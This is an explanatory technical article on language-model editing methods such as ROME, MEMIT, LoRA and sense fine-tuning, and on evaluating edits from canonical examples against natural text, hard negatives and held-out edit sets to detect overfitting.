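# Evaluating model edits on canonical examples and the risk of overfitting to their wording

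## What a model edit is, and two ways to overfit its wording

Model editing is a family of techniques for changing one fact or habit of a trained language model without retraining it. Facts go out of date after training ends, models get some facts wrong, and retraining costs too much to repeat for every correction. Editing costs less partly because it needs so little material, often one short sentence stating the new fact. But the model may learn the sentence without learning the fact, and a developer may choose a method that works on twenty such sentences but fails on others.

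A language model is a probability distribution over continuations of a text. Given a prefix $x$, it assigns each token $w$ in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a probability $p_\theta(w \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, the probability of "Port Louis" after "The capital of Mauritius is" is the probability of "Port" times the probability of "Louis" once "Port" has been added to the prefix. "The" and "near" are also likely next words after the original prefix, as Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, so even a model that has learned the right capital gives a good deal of probability to other continuations.

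A model edit is a targeted change to a trained model, meant to alter one behaviour or fact and leave the rest alone. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Mauritius is" with "Antananarivo", the capital of Madagascar. To correct this, the edit prompt would be "The capital of Mauritius is", and the edit target would be "Port Louis", the continuation that the edited model should give. Hewitt and colleagues, from whom the example comes, call the prompt and target together a canonical example, meaning a short, formulaic statement of a wanted or unwanted behaviour, from which the model has to learn something that also holds in natural text.

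Researchers often write the fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, in this case Mauritius, capital and Port Louis. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) treats the relation as a function. "Capital of" maps Madagascar to Antananarivo and Chad to N'Djamena. An edit changes the function's value at one point, Mauritius, and should leave every other value unchanged.

### Five prompts about one capital

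Whether an edit has done this is something one can only find out by trying prompts. Five are enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| Prompt | Kind of prompt | Continuation wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Mauritius is | edit prompt | Port Louis |
| The city where the government of Mauritius sits is | paraphrase prompt | Port Louis |
| Mauritius is an island state, and its capital bears the name | paraphrase prompt | Port Louis |
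| The currency of Mauritius is the Mauritian | neighbourhood prompt, same subject | rupee |
| The capital of Madagascar is | neighbourhood prompt, same relation | Antananarivo |

A paraphrase prompt rewords the edit prompt and should get the same edited answer. A neighbourhood prompt resembles the edit prompt, but its answer should not change. Efficacy is success on the edit prompt. Generalisation is success on paraphrase prompts, or on other inputs that the edit should cover. Specificity is how well the edit leaves other answers unchanged. Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality".

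Evaluating an edit requires a rule for what counts as success. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, count an edit as reliable if its target is the model's most probable answer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, describe a weaker condition, that the new answer has become more probable than the old one. An edit from "Antananarivo" to "Port Louis" meets only the weaker condition if the edited model gives "Port Louis" a probability of 6%, "Antananarivo" 4% and "the" 30%.

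The bigger choice in measuring specificity is which prompts to try. Mitchell and colleagues draw an unrelated input at random, such as a question about Messi's team after an edit about the British prime minister. They then measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. Meng and colleagues ask about similar subjects, such as which sport Kobe Bryant plays after an edit to Michael Jordan's. The question-writing instructions in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead specify questions about other facts concerning the edited entity, such as the United Kingdom's currency after an edit to its head of state. A random question about football would probably not show that the edited model now gives Port Louis as Madagascar's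 capital, and a question about Madagascar would not show that it now gives Port Louis as the Mauritian currency.

Some neighbourhood prompts are hard negatives, written to make an edit apply where it should not. For capitals, Hewitt and colleagues use paragraphs that mention the country and then require the name of one of its other cities. An example would be a passage about Mauritian towns that stops just before "Curepipe".

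### How the methods make the change

Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to lower $-\log p_\theta(\text{Port Louis} \mid \text{The capital of Mauritius is})$. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on general text.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights. For a chosen weight matrix $M$, it trains only a correction $QR$, the product of two thin matrices, and the edited model uses $M + QR$ in place of $M$. *LoRA* (2021) presents this as a way to adapt very large models with far fewer trainable parameters. For editing, the hope is that a more constrained change will also overfit less.

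Learned editors pass the gradient through a second network before changing the weights. In MEND, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, small auxiliary networks turn the fine-tuning gradient for one edit into a more targeted weight change. The researchers train these networks beforehand on sample edits, using one loss term that rewards the right answer on a rephrased prompt and another that penalizes any change in output on an unrelated input.

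Locate-then-edit methods start with a hypothesis about where a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) places them in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The paper's method, ROME, treats one such layer's matrix $W$ as a store of key-value pairs. The key $k_*$ is the layer's internal representation of "Mauritius", and the value $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model continue with "Port Louis". ROME makes a rank-one change to $W$ so that the new matrix $\hat{W}$ satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

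MEMIT, from Meng and colleagues' mass-editing paper, applies the same idea to thousands of facts at once. For each fact, it computes the internal state that the subject's last token should have, then spreads the necessary change roughly equally over several layers.

GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores edits separately. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes a codebook at one layer, where each entry holds a key (the layer's activation on the edit prompt), a value that leads to the edit target, and a radius. If a new prompt's activation falls within a key's radius, the model uses the stored value; otherwise it runs as before. A larger radius covers more paraphrases of the edit prompt, but also more prompts the edit should not affect.

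WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix and writes the edits into the copy. At run time, a routing rule measures how differently the copy and the original respond to the prompt. The model uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold, and the original otherwise.

### What one sentence leaves open

All these methods start from an example that fits more than one rule. "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis" fits at least three. The first changes what the model gives as the capital of Mauritius and nothing else. The second produces "Port Louis" after any text that mentions Mauritius, and the third produces it only after the exact words "The capital of Mauritius is". All three can give the training sentence the same probability, so a loss computed on that sentence alone cannot distinguish them.

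Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, put this in terms of identifiability. The edit specifies a target distribution $p$ over one string. Any other query $z$ has $p(z) = 0$, so two models can fit the edit perfectly (zero divergence from $p$) and still give opposite answers to $z$. There may be infinitely many such models. Which one the developer gets depends on inductive bias in a broad sense: the model's starting weights, the layers the method may change, and how the optimiser happens to run.

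An inductive bias can be ambiguous too. ROME and MEMIT write the new fact at the representation of the subject, which is present whether the prompt asks for the capital of Mauritius or its currency. Ye and colleagues observe that MEMIT's design is therefore compatible with both the intended update and a cruder rule that outputs the target whenever the subject appears. Several methods add information to narrow this down. ROME's optimisation includes a term that keeps the model's predictions after "Mauritius is a" close to what they were, and the method in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* keeps the internal states fixed for a few other subjects of the same relation. Both additions are sensible, but the guidance about scope comes from the method's designer because the sentence does not contain it.

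Sometimes nobody can say what the right scope of an edit is. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a lone prompt-and-answer pair leaves the editing problem "underdefined" because it has no source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. Many updates also fit several possible worlds. For example, an update saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where he or she lives instead. Port Louis is an easier case, but one can still ask how the edited model should handle a novel in which the government has moved to Curepipe.

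Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. They note that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they specify it with examples of inputs inside and outside it. Any set of paraphrase and neighbourhood prompts also defines scope by example, so whoever writes the set decides what the edit means. For instance, the instructions in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* rule out specificity questions about changes of political office, because another edit in the same batch may have changed those answers on purpose.

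### Edit overfitting and development overfitting

Edit overfitting occurs when the edited model ties the edit target to words or patterns in the edit prompt rather than to the prompt's meaning. In the narrow form, the model gives "Port Louis" after the training sentence's exact opening but "Antananarivo" after both paraphrases. Zhang, Ye and colleagues built the EVOKE benchmark to measure overfitting in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024). They concentrate on a broad form, in which the model gives the target too often. The model may have learned to go from the subject to the target, so that it gives "Port Louis" as the currency of Mauritius, or from the relation to the target, so that it gives "Port Louis" as the capital of Madagascar. It may also give the target whenever the subject and relation appear together, even when asked for the population of the capital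 of Mauritius.

Paraphrase prompts detect the narrow form of overfitting, but not a link from subject to target. Both paraphrases in the table mention Mauritius, so a model that answers "Port Louis" whenever a prompt mentions the island passes them. Only the currency prompt would reveal the link.

Development overfitting occurs when a developer chooses an editing method and settings that suit the edits used for testing them, but score worse on new edits. The settings include the learning rate, the number of training steps, the layers to change and, in GRACE, the radius. A developer tries several combinations on a set of edits and keeps the best. Because the fault is in this choice, one can't find it by examining a single edited model.

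Suppose a developer has twenty country-and-capital edits, including one for Mauritius, and two paraphrase prompts for each. At the first learning rate, the edited model gives "Port Louis" only after the edit prompt, so the paraphrase prompts reveal edit overfitting. The developer tries ten settings in all and keeps the one at which the most edits pass on their paraphrases. The model now gives "Port Louis" under all three wordings, but the same setting may not work for "The capital of the Comoros is Moroni". Perhaps the learning rate was just large enough for capitals to which the model already gave some probability, and Moroni had almost none. More paraphrases about Mauritius would not reveal this, because they vary the wording and keep the edits the same.

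Luck alone can produce such a gap. Let every one of the ten settings have a true success rate of one half on any edit, with all successes independent. Each setting then passes 10 of the 20 edits on average, but the best of the ten passes about 13.4 on average, or 67%, and on twenty new edits it drops back to an expected 50%. (Real settings tend to fail on the same edits, which would narrow the gap.)

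The safeguard is to test on a fresh set of edits with its own evaluation set, neither of which the developer used to choose settings. Hewitt and colleagues did this because they believed that a separate evaluation set alone might let development "overfit to the exact choice of canonical examples". They offer this as a reason for caution, not as a measured result.

A held-out pair does not eliminate edit overfitting, though. A method that associates Port Louis with every mention of Mauritius will very likely associate Moroni with every mention of the Comoros. Its specificity will be as poor on the new edits as on the old ones, with no drop in the score to reveal the problem.

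## Learning from one simple statement and testing on natural text

A model that has learned the capital of Mauritius should be able to name it in the middle of a travel article as well as after "The capital of Mauritius is". Hewitt and colleagues test for this by editing the model from a simple example and taking all the test prompts from a different, usually more complicated kind of text. They first presented the idea in a workshop paper, *Teaching Language Models with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), where they wanted an edited model to generalise to naturalistic examples, stay within a bound of the original model's loss, and do well on hard negatives.

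In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) compares an edit to a medicine, which should fix one problem without causing others. He cites an *xkcd* joke that a drug may kill cancer cells in a petri dish, but so does a handgun. Likewise, a high score on the edited facts means little if the edit has ruined the rest of the model. He also wants the test text to be harder than the training text, because natural contexts will always differ from the simple strings in the edit.

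The setting consists of canonical examples with loss functions, a more complex evaluation set, a threshold for success, and a limit on how much the model may get worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Losses and the success rule

A canonical example consists of a prefix $x$, one or two continuations $y^A$ and $y^B$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ that encodes the developer's preference. To make a good continuation more probable, the developer minimizes $-\log p_\theta(y^A \mid x)$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. To make a bad continuation less probable, the developer minimizes $\log p_\theta(y^B \mid x)$. If the developer wants "she" and "he" to be equally likely after "The nurse said", the loss is $|\log p_\theta(y^B \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^A \mid x)|$, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A subject-relation-object triple could not express this last preference,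 so canonical examples cover more than facts.

Each evaluation example has its own prefix and continuations, a loss function, and a threshold $\delta$. The edited model succeeds on the example if

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y^A, y^B) < \delta,$$

and its score is the share of evaluation examples on which it succeeds. For capitals, Hewitt and colleagues require a probability of 20%, so $\delta = -\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$. A model that gives "Port Louis" 25% has a loss of 1.39 and passes. At 15% the loss is 1.90, and the model fails.

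The 20% threshold allows for the fact that "the" and other words remain likely even when the model knows the capital. It also fails a model that gives the new answer only a few percent, even if that is more than it gives the old answer. But a threshold is all-or-nothing, so an edit that raises the right capital from 1% to 19% gets no credit, while one that raises it from 19% to 21% counts as a full success. There is also no theory for choosing the number, and the researchers say that whoever builds the dataset should set it from prior knowledge of what an acceptable loss would be.

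### The degradation bound

The fourth part compares the edited model $p_\theta$ with the original $p_{\theta_0}$ on a general corpus $G$, here a portion of the web-text collection OpenWebText. The edited model must satisfy

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_G[-\log p_\theta(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_G[-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]} \le 1 + \epsilon.$$

If the original model has a loss of 3.0 and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the edited model's loss may be at most $3.0 \times 1.0001 = 3.0003$. Hewitt and colleagues use $\epsilon$ values of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which would limit the edited model's loss in this example to 3.003, 3.0003 and 3.00003. They call the set of models within each limit a "degradation ball". The bound is a ratio because the same absolute increase, say 0.01, matters more for a model with a loss of 2.3 than for one with a loss of 3.4.

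The bound also determines when training stops. The researchers train for at most ten passes over the edits and keep the model from the last pass that satisfies the bound, or from an earlier one if their tuning runs stopped earlier. They tune on one set of edits and report scores on another. A method that learns the edits quickly but damages general prediction therefore has to stop early, which lowers its score.

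Even such a small limit allows large changes on a few tokens, because it applies to an average. If the loss is averaged over tokens, an increase of 0.0003 could come from an increase of 3 on one token in every ten thousand and no change anywhere else. An increase of 3 makes the correct token about twenty times less probable. Text about Mauritius probably makes up less than one ten-thousandth of a general web corpus, so an edit could badly damage the model's knowledge of the island and still satisfy the middle bound. Detecting this damage requires test prompts closely related to the edit.

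### Six datasets

Hewitt and colleagues built three datasets and adapted three existing ones. In the table, an arrow separates the prefix from the continuation that the loss applies to.

| Dataset | Training example | Evaluation example | Threshold for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The capital of Romania is → Bucuresti | A paragraph on Romania's culture and its capital, ending "lies the city of" → Bucuresti | at least 20% on the capital ($\delta \approx 1.61$) |
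| Company | The CEO of Renault is → Luca de Meo | A paragraph on Renault's history, ending "This brings us to" → Luca de Meo | at least 5% on the name ($\delta \approx 3.00$) |
| Stereoset | An aspect of researchers is → coldhearted (unwanted) | Researchers can be → coldhearted (unwanted) | below 0.1% on the stereotype ($\delta \approx -6.91$) |
| Gender Bias | The nurse said → she / he | I went over to talk to the nurse; → she / he | the two probabilities within a factor of 1.5 ($\delta \approx 0.41$) |
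| Temporal | A paragraph by GPT-4 about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | The opening of her Wikipedia article, as far as "Born in" → Pasadena | at least 5% on the named entity ($\delta \approx 3.00$) |
| Hard Syntax | The pilots → screen (not "screens") incoming flight data | The author that likes the assistants → screens (not "screen") new documentaries frequently | correct form 16 times as probable ($\delta \approx -2.77$) |

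The paper prints the Hard Syntax threshold as $\log 16$, but the loss is minus the logarithm of the ratio of the correct form's probability to the incorrect form's, so the correct form is more than sixteen times as likely only when the loss is below $-\log 16$. With the printed sign, a model would pass even if it preferred the wrong verb form by ten to one. Unedited models pass only about 55% of the examples, which fits the stricter threshold of $-\log 16$ much better.

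The test text differs from the training text much more in some datasets than in others. In Country, the average length increases from about 10 tokens in training to about 110 in testing, while in Company it increases from 12 to 37. Stereoset's test sentences are no longer than its training sentences (about 8 tokens against 9), but they come from an existing benchmark and don't follow the training template. Hard Syntax uses the same verbs in more complex sentences, where a second noun between the subject and its verb can lead the model to choose the wrong verb ending.

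The Country and Company paragraphs are also only loosely "natural text". GPT-4 wrote about five for each edit, following instructions to mention the country, bring up the idea of a capital, and make it rather clear that the capital was coming next. A model that passes can therefore produce the fact at the end of a long, unfamiliar passage that leads up to it, but it might not use the fact without that lead-up, for example when working out which city an ambassador to Romania lives in.

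Temporal departs furthest from the pattern. It covers people, companies and ideas that became newly relevant after 2019, and its training texts are whole paragraphs, averaging 137 tokens, compared with about 100 for the evaluation texts. GPT-4 wrote each training paragraph from the entity's name alone, while the evaluation tests for a named entity from the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article, which the training paragraph may not contain. If GPT-4 did not mention Pasadena, the paragraph gives the model no direct way to learn where Bridgers was born, and a failure is weak evidence about the editing method.

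Gender Bias has a different gap. Its loss compares only the probabilities of "she" and "he", so a model that gives each of them one chance in a million passes. The researchers note that they require the two pronouns to be equally likely, but not to be likely relative to other pronouns.

### Hard negatives

Each of the six datasets has its own set of hard negatives. For example, a passage in the Country set describes Japan's well-preserved traditional temples and ends with "the city of", which should be followed by "Kyoto". If an edit on "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" has taught the model to produce "Tokyo" whenever the next word should be a Japanese city, the probability of "Kyoto" will fall.

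A language model also helped to write these passages. The instructions were to put a fact about the other city before its name, and to choose a fact that was not true of the capital. If a passage fitted both Tokyo and Kyoto, the scoring would mark a model down for a reasonable guess.

The other sets look for overgeneralisation in different places:

- Company has paragraphs about firms outside the edit set, such as WeWork under Sandeep Mathrani, to check that Luca de Meo has not become everybody's chief executive.
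- Temporal has facts about entities outside the edit set, such as the asteroid Gaspra after a description of the *Galileo* probe.
- Stereoset has dictionary definitions of the groups in the edits. A model that has become much worse at predicting what "manager" means has probably lost more than a stereotype.
- Gender Bias has passages in which the nurse is already "her", so the next pronoun should be "she".
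- Hard Syntax has ordinary sentences with the same nouns and verbs, to check that the model still handles their meaning.

Each set would detect only one kind of overfitting. The Country passages would reveal a link from the subject to the target (Japan to Tokyo). They contain no other country's capital, so they would miss a link from the relation to the target, which would make the model name Tokyo as the capital of South Korea as well. The Company paragraphs would reveal whether the model names one firm's chief executive for other firms, but not whether it names Luca de Meo where the text calls for Renault's founder. Like the Company paragraphs, the CounterFact benchmark's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject.

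The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the true continuation, which Hewitt and colleagues compare before and after editing. They set no threshold because they found it less clear how much change to allow. They also rejected the usual alternative, which penalises any difference from the original model's predictions, because an edited model that becomes better at predicting "Kyoto" has improved, even if nobody intended that. The drawback of averaging is that gains on some passages can offset damage on others.

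### Results on the Pythia models

Hewitt and colleagues first experimented with seven Pythia models, which share one training corpus and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT, mostly at the middle bound, $\epsilon = 0.0001$, and averaged the results over ten runs.

LoRA did best on average and at nearly every model size. Full fine-tuning did worst, perhaps because it cannot confine its changes to one part of the model. Hard Syntax improved substantially, but none of the three methods meaningfully improved results on Stereoset or Temporal. The noisy training paragraphs are a likely cause for Temporal. For Stereoset, one sentence may convey too little, since the model has to infer from a single unwanted statement, such as "Researchers are coldhearted", that it should avoid the attribute in other sentences too.

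Models of different sizes are hard to compare because their scores differ before editing. Models with fewer than a billion parameters passed Stereoset and Gender Bias very often before any editing, because they had not yet learned the biases that these datasets test. On these two datasets, an edit's effect can therefore be judged only by the change in score. On Country, Company, Temporal and Hard Syntax, larger models started with higher scores, as expected.

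Most hard-negative losses changed very little compared with the differences between model sizes. The exception was Gender Bias, where LoRA and full fine-tuning made the models noticeably worse at repeating a pronoun that the passage had already used. This is overgeneralisation, because the model has learned to balance "she" and "he" after "nurse" and does so even when the text has already shown which pronoun is right. MEMIT did the least harm on hard negatives and even reduced the loss slightly on almost every dataset. Hewitt and colleagues find this unintuitive and suggest that MEMIT may make text resembling the training examples more likely in general. They conclude that LoRA overgeneralises somewhat and MEMIT undergeneralises. A method that barely changes the model will always do well on hard negatives, so MEMIT's good result there is unimpressive when its gains are small too.

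In his thesis, Hewitt writes of LoRA's success, "It's not satisfying, but it is effective." LoRA made more precise repairs than MEMIT, even though researchers designed MEMIT around a theory of where models store facts and LoRA needs no such theory.

### MEMIT with and without the subject

The ranking of LoRA above MEMIT depends heavily on the input each method receives. MEMIT edits at the last token of the subject, so it needs a prompt, a target, and a subject that appears verbatim in the prompt. Fine-tuning needs only a prefix and a continuation. To give all the methods the same input, Hewitt and colleagues passed MEMIT the entire prefix as the subject. For "The capital of Romania is", this means MEMIT edits at "is" instead of at the last token of "Romania".

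They then reran MEMIT in what they call an oracle setting, with the real subject (here, "Romania") marked. The table gives the percentage-point change in success rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

| Dataset | MEMIT, plain strings | MEMIT, subject marked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Bias | 7.3 | 32.2 | 24.9 |
| Company | 1.7 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| Country | 2.7 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
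| Stereoset | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard Syntax | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Temporal | −0.1 | not reported | n/a |

Both versions use the same sentence and target, and the marked version adds only where in the sentence the edit belongs. With that addition, the gain on Country is almost eight times as large. The likely reason is that a long passage about Romania contains the word "Romania" but usually not the words "The capital of Romania is", so a change at the country's name is much more likely to affect the passage than a change at the "is" of one particular sentence.

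So MEMIT's ability to generalise beyond the edit sentence comes largely from information that the sentence does not contain. Someone has to mark which words are the subject, and this gives the method a good deal of information about which features of the wording matter. A score with the subject marked therefore measures the method and this hint together, and is not directly comparable with the score of a method that received only strings.

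The plain-string comparison may be unfair to MEMIT for facts, because most people who want to correct a capital know that the sentence is about a country and can mark the country with almost no effort. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a developer with this information may want to use MEMIT. They prefer plain strings because they expect that setting to apply more broadly, and the Hard Syntax and Stereoset results support them to some extent. In "The senators smile and beat the opposition", one can mark "senators" as the subject, but the behaviour to be learned concerns the verb, and marking the subject did not help. The large gain on Gender Bias surprised the researchers because that dataset isn't about facts. One possible explanation is that the bias belongs to the career noun, so the noun's representation is a good place to correct it.

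The marked scores do not show whether the model has learned a fact, because a crude link from "Romania" to "Bucuresti" would raise the Country score as much as the correct rule would.

### Sense fine-tuning

The paper also proposes its own editing method, which relies on an unusual kind of model. In a Backpack language model, each vocabulary item has several fixed vectors, called sense vectors, which tend to capture different uses of the word. The model in these experiments has 170 million parameters and 16 sense vectors for each item, about 804,000 in all. To predict the next token after position $t$, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, each with its own weight:

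$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{tj\ell}\, c(x_j)_\ell, \qquad p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(E h_t).$$

Here $c(x_j)_\ell$ is sense vector $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, and $E$ turns the sum into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A transformer computes the non-negative weights $\alpha_{tj\ell}$ from the context, but the sense vectors do not depend on the context.

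Sense fine-tuning changes a few of these vectors and freezes almost everything else. For each canonical example, it ranks the sense vectors by their weight in predicting the target, minus a multiple of their usual weight on general text. This favours vectors that matter to the example but seldom elsewhere. It then trains roughly the top ten by gradient descent, with the same penalty for drifting from the original model that the researchers use in ordinary fine-tuning.

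One of the paper's examples is "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The model splits "Nauru" into pieces, and the method selects sense vectors belonging to the piece "aur". Training moves these vectors towards the embeddings of "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of "Yaren". Whenever the transformer then gives weight to one of these vectors, the scores of both pieces rise. For instance, if training raises the score of "Y" under one vector by 2, and that vector has a weight of 0.5 in some sentence, the score of "Y" in that sentence rises by 1 and its odds grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

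This makes the change predictable, but also very close to the crude rule that links a subject to a target. The vector pushes towards "Yaren" in every context, and only the frozen weights can limit this, for example by giving the vector little weight when a passage is about Nauru's currency. Performance on hard negatives should therefore get somewhat worse, and it does. The table averages over the six datasets. It shows gains in percentage points, from a starting success rate of 29.6%, and losses in performance as increases in the negative log-likelihood of the correct continuation, which started at 24.8.

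| $\epsilon$ | Gain: full fine-tuning | Gain: LoRA | Gain: sense fine-tuning | Cost: full fine-tuning | Cost: LoRA | Cost: sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

At the strictest bound, sense fine-tuning gained 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for full fine-tuning and 0.1 for LoRA, with no measurable average increase in loss on hard negatives. At the loosest bound, it gained 8.6 points but raised the hard-negative loss by 2.2. The two bounds produce different edited models, so a developer who chooses the strictest one gives up some of the gain to avoid the added loss.

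Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. At the strictest bound, Gender Bias improved by 12.0 points and Hard Syntax by 10.6, together more than three quarters of the total. On Country, which tests capitals, the success rate rose by 2.6 points, from 9.9% to only 12.5%, compared with gains of 2.0 points for full fine-tuning and 1.7 for LoRA. The full fine-tuning figure has a standard error of 0.4, so the lead over it is uncertain. The method looks very good for balancing pronouns, but only slightly better than its rivals for teaching a small model new capitals. The harm on hard negatives was just as uneven. At the loosest bound, nearly all of it came from Stereoset (7.2) and Hard Syntax (5.4), while Country added only 0.2.

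Few people use Backpack models, so Hewitt and colleagues also tried to carry the edits over to GPT-J, a transformer of six billion parameters, about 35 times the size of the Backpack. At each step they take the logarithm of the edited Backpack's probabilities, subtract that of the unedited Backpack's, and add the difference to GPT-J's own scores:

$$\log p_{\text{large}}^{\text{edited}} = \log p_{\text{large}} + \beta\,(\log p_{\text{small}}^{\text{edited}} - \log p_{\text{small}}) + \text{constant}.$$

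With $\beta = 1$, if a word's probability tripled in the Backpack, its probability in GPT-J also triples, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The researchers keep $\beta$ as close to 1 as they can without exceeding the degradation bound. GPT-J's weights do not change.

The best method now depended on the bound. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, full fine-tuning of GPT-J led with an average gain of 11.5 points, ahead of LoRA with 10.8 and the Backpack combination with 8.3. At 0.0001, LoRA led with 6.1, against 5.6 for the combination and 2.3 for full fine-tuning. At 0.00001, the combination led with 4.1, LoRA gained 1.0 and full fine-tuning gained nothing. An evaluation at only one of these bounds could therefore have ranked any of the three first. Results on individual datasets varied even more with the bound. On Company, LoRA gained 16.6 points at 0.0001 and 0.0 at 0.00001. At 0.0001,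 LoRA was also well ahead of the combination on both datasets of one-sentence facts (11.1 against 6.4 on Country, 16.6 against 1.0 on Company), so the overall advantage of sense fine-tuning does not extend to the kind of edit most of the literature studies.

### Age of the results and later use

These results are from 2024, and the small models tested were already dated. GPT-J appeared in 2021, and the largest Pythia model in the experiments has 6.9 billion parameters. Model size clearly matters to the test. Before any editing, GPT-J passed 42.8% of the Country examples and the Backpack only 9.9%, so there might be few capitals left to teach a much larger model. The ranking of the methods might also change, especially since it already changes with the bound. Hewitt himself wrote in his thesis that the Backpack's fixes were too low-level to interest the wider community, and that he thought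 the Backpack was unlikely to catch on.

Later papers have kept parts of the test design. Wang and colleagues used the Temporal dataset for out-of-distribution tests of WISE, their method for making many edits in sequence. *MEMOIR* (2025) and *LOKI* (2026), which also propose methods for long sequences of edits, use it too. They check specificity on text from the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' hard negatives for this dataset were Wikipedia passages about other entities.

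The test in *MEMOIR* differs from the original. The edit prompt is the beginning of an entity's Wikipedia article, and the edit target is the noisy paragraph by GPT-4. The evaluation uses the same prompt and measures the loss on the article's real continuation. Success requires a loss below $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$, compared with $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.00$ in the original. The new threshold is far stricter, but the edit and the test now share a prompt, so the test cannot show whether an edit works only after that exact wording.

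*LOKI* describes the dataset as a test of whether edits on formulaic examples generalise to complex natural text. That description fits Country and Company much better than Temporal, whose training texts are paragraphs rather than single formulaic sentences.

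## Choosing settings on one set of edits and testing on another

Evaluators must choose an editing method's learning rate and other settings before scoring it, and the best choice varies widely. When Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the Backpack model under the middle degradation bound, the best learning rate they found was $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ for Country and $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ for Stereoset, about 680 times smaller. In early experiments, they found every method highly sensitive to these settings, because a slightly wrong learning rate takes the model outside the bound.

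Machine learning researchers usually address development overfitting by choosing settings on one evaluation set and reporting scores on another. Hewitt and colleagues also use different edits for validation and testing. Their validation pair consists of training edits $T_1$ and an evaluation set $E_1$, and their test pair, $T_2$ and $E_2$, is nearly the same size.

### The procedure step by step

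1. For each combination of dataset, model and method, the researchers draw configurations at random, ten for the Pythia models and GPT-J and 25 for the Backpack. A LoRA configuration, for example, has a learning rate between $10^{-6.5}$ and $10^{-2}$, a penalty weight between 0.1 and 1, a rank from 1 to 256, and a share of the model's layers to change.
2. They edit the original model on $T_1$ with each configuration. They keep the last training pass at which the model still satisfies the degradation bound, and score that model on $E_1$.
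3. They select the configuration with the best score and note the pass at which it stopped.
4. They return to the original model, edit it on $T_2$ with the selected configuration, and score it on $E_2$.

The test run stops at the last pass within the bound or at the pass noted in step 3, whichever comes first. Suppose the validation run stayed within the bound up to pass 6. A test run that could have continued to pass 8 also stops at 6, while one that breaks the bound during pass 5 goes back to pass 4. The rule uses only the loss on general text, so the answers in $E_2$ don't affect when training ends.

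The search budget is a compromise between computation and the chance of finding good settings. If a tenth of the possible configurations are good, ten random draws have a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of including at least one of them, and 25 draws have a 93% chance. A method can therefore do badly in the Pythia experiments because the search missed its good settings. Hewitt and colleagues attribute the high variance between Pythia models to the difficulty of finding good settings for each one.

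### Why a new evaluation set is not enough

Let $S(\lambda, T, E)$ be the success rate when a developer edits on $T$ with setting $\lambda$ and scores the model on $E$. One can split it into three parts:

$$S(\lambda, T, E) = \mu(\lambda) + a(\lambda, T) + b(\lambda, T, E).$$

Here $\mu(\lambda)$ is the setting's average success over all edits of this kind, which the developer wants to know. The term $a$ is how much these particular edits happen to suit the setting, and $b$ is the effect of chance in the choice of test items.

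The setting that scores best on $T_1$ and $E_1$ tends to have a high $\mu$, but also a positive $a$ and a positive $b$. If the developer then scores it on $T_1$ and a new set $E_2$, the luck in $b$ averages out, but $a$ remains because the edits are the same. Only a score on $T_2$ and $E_2$ removes both. This is why the researchers worry about overfitting to the exact choice of canonical examples.

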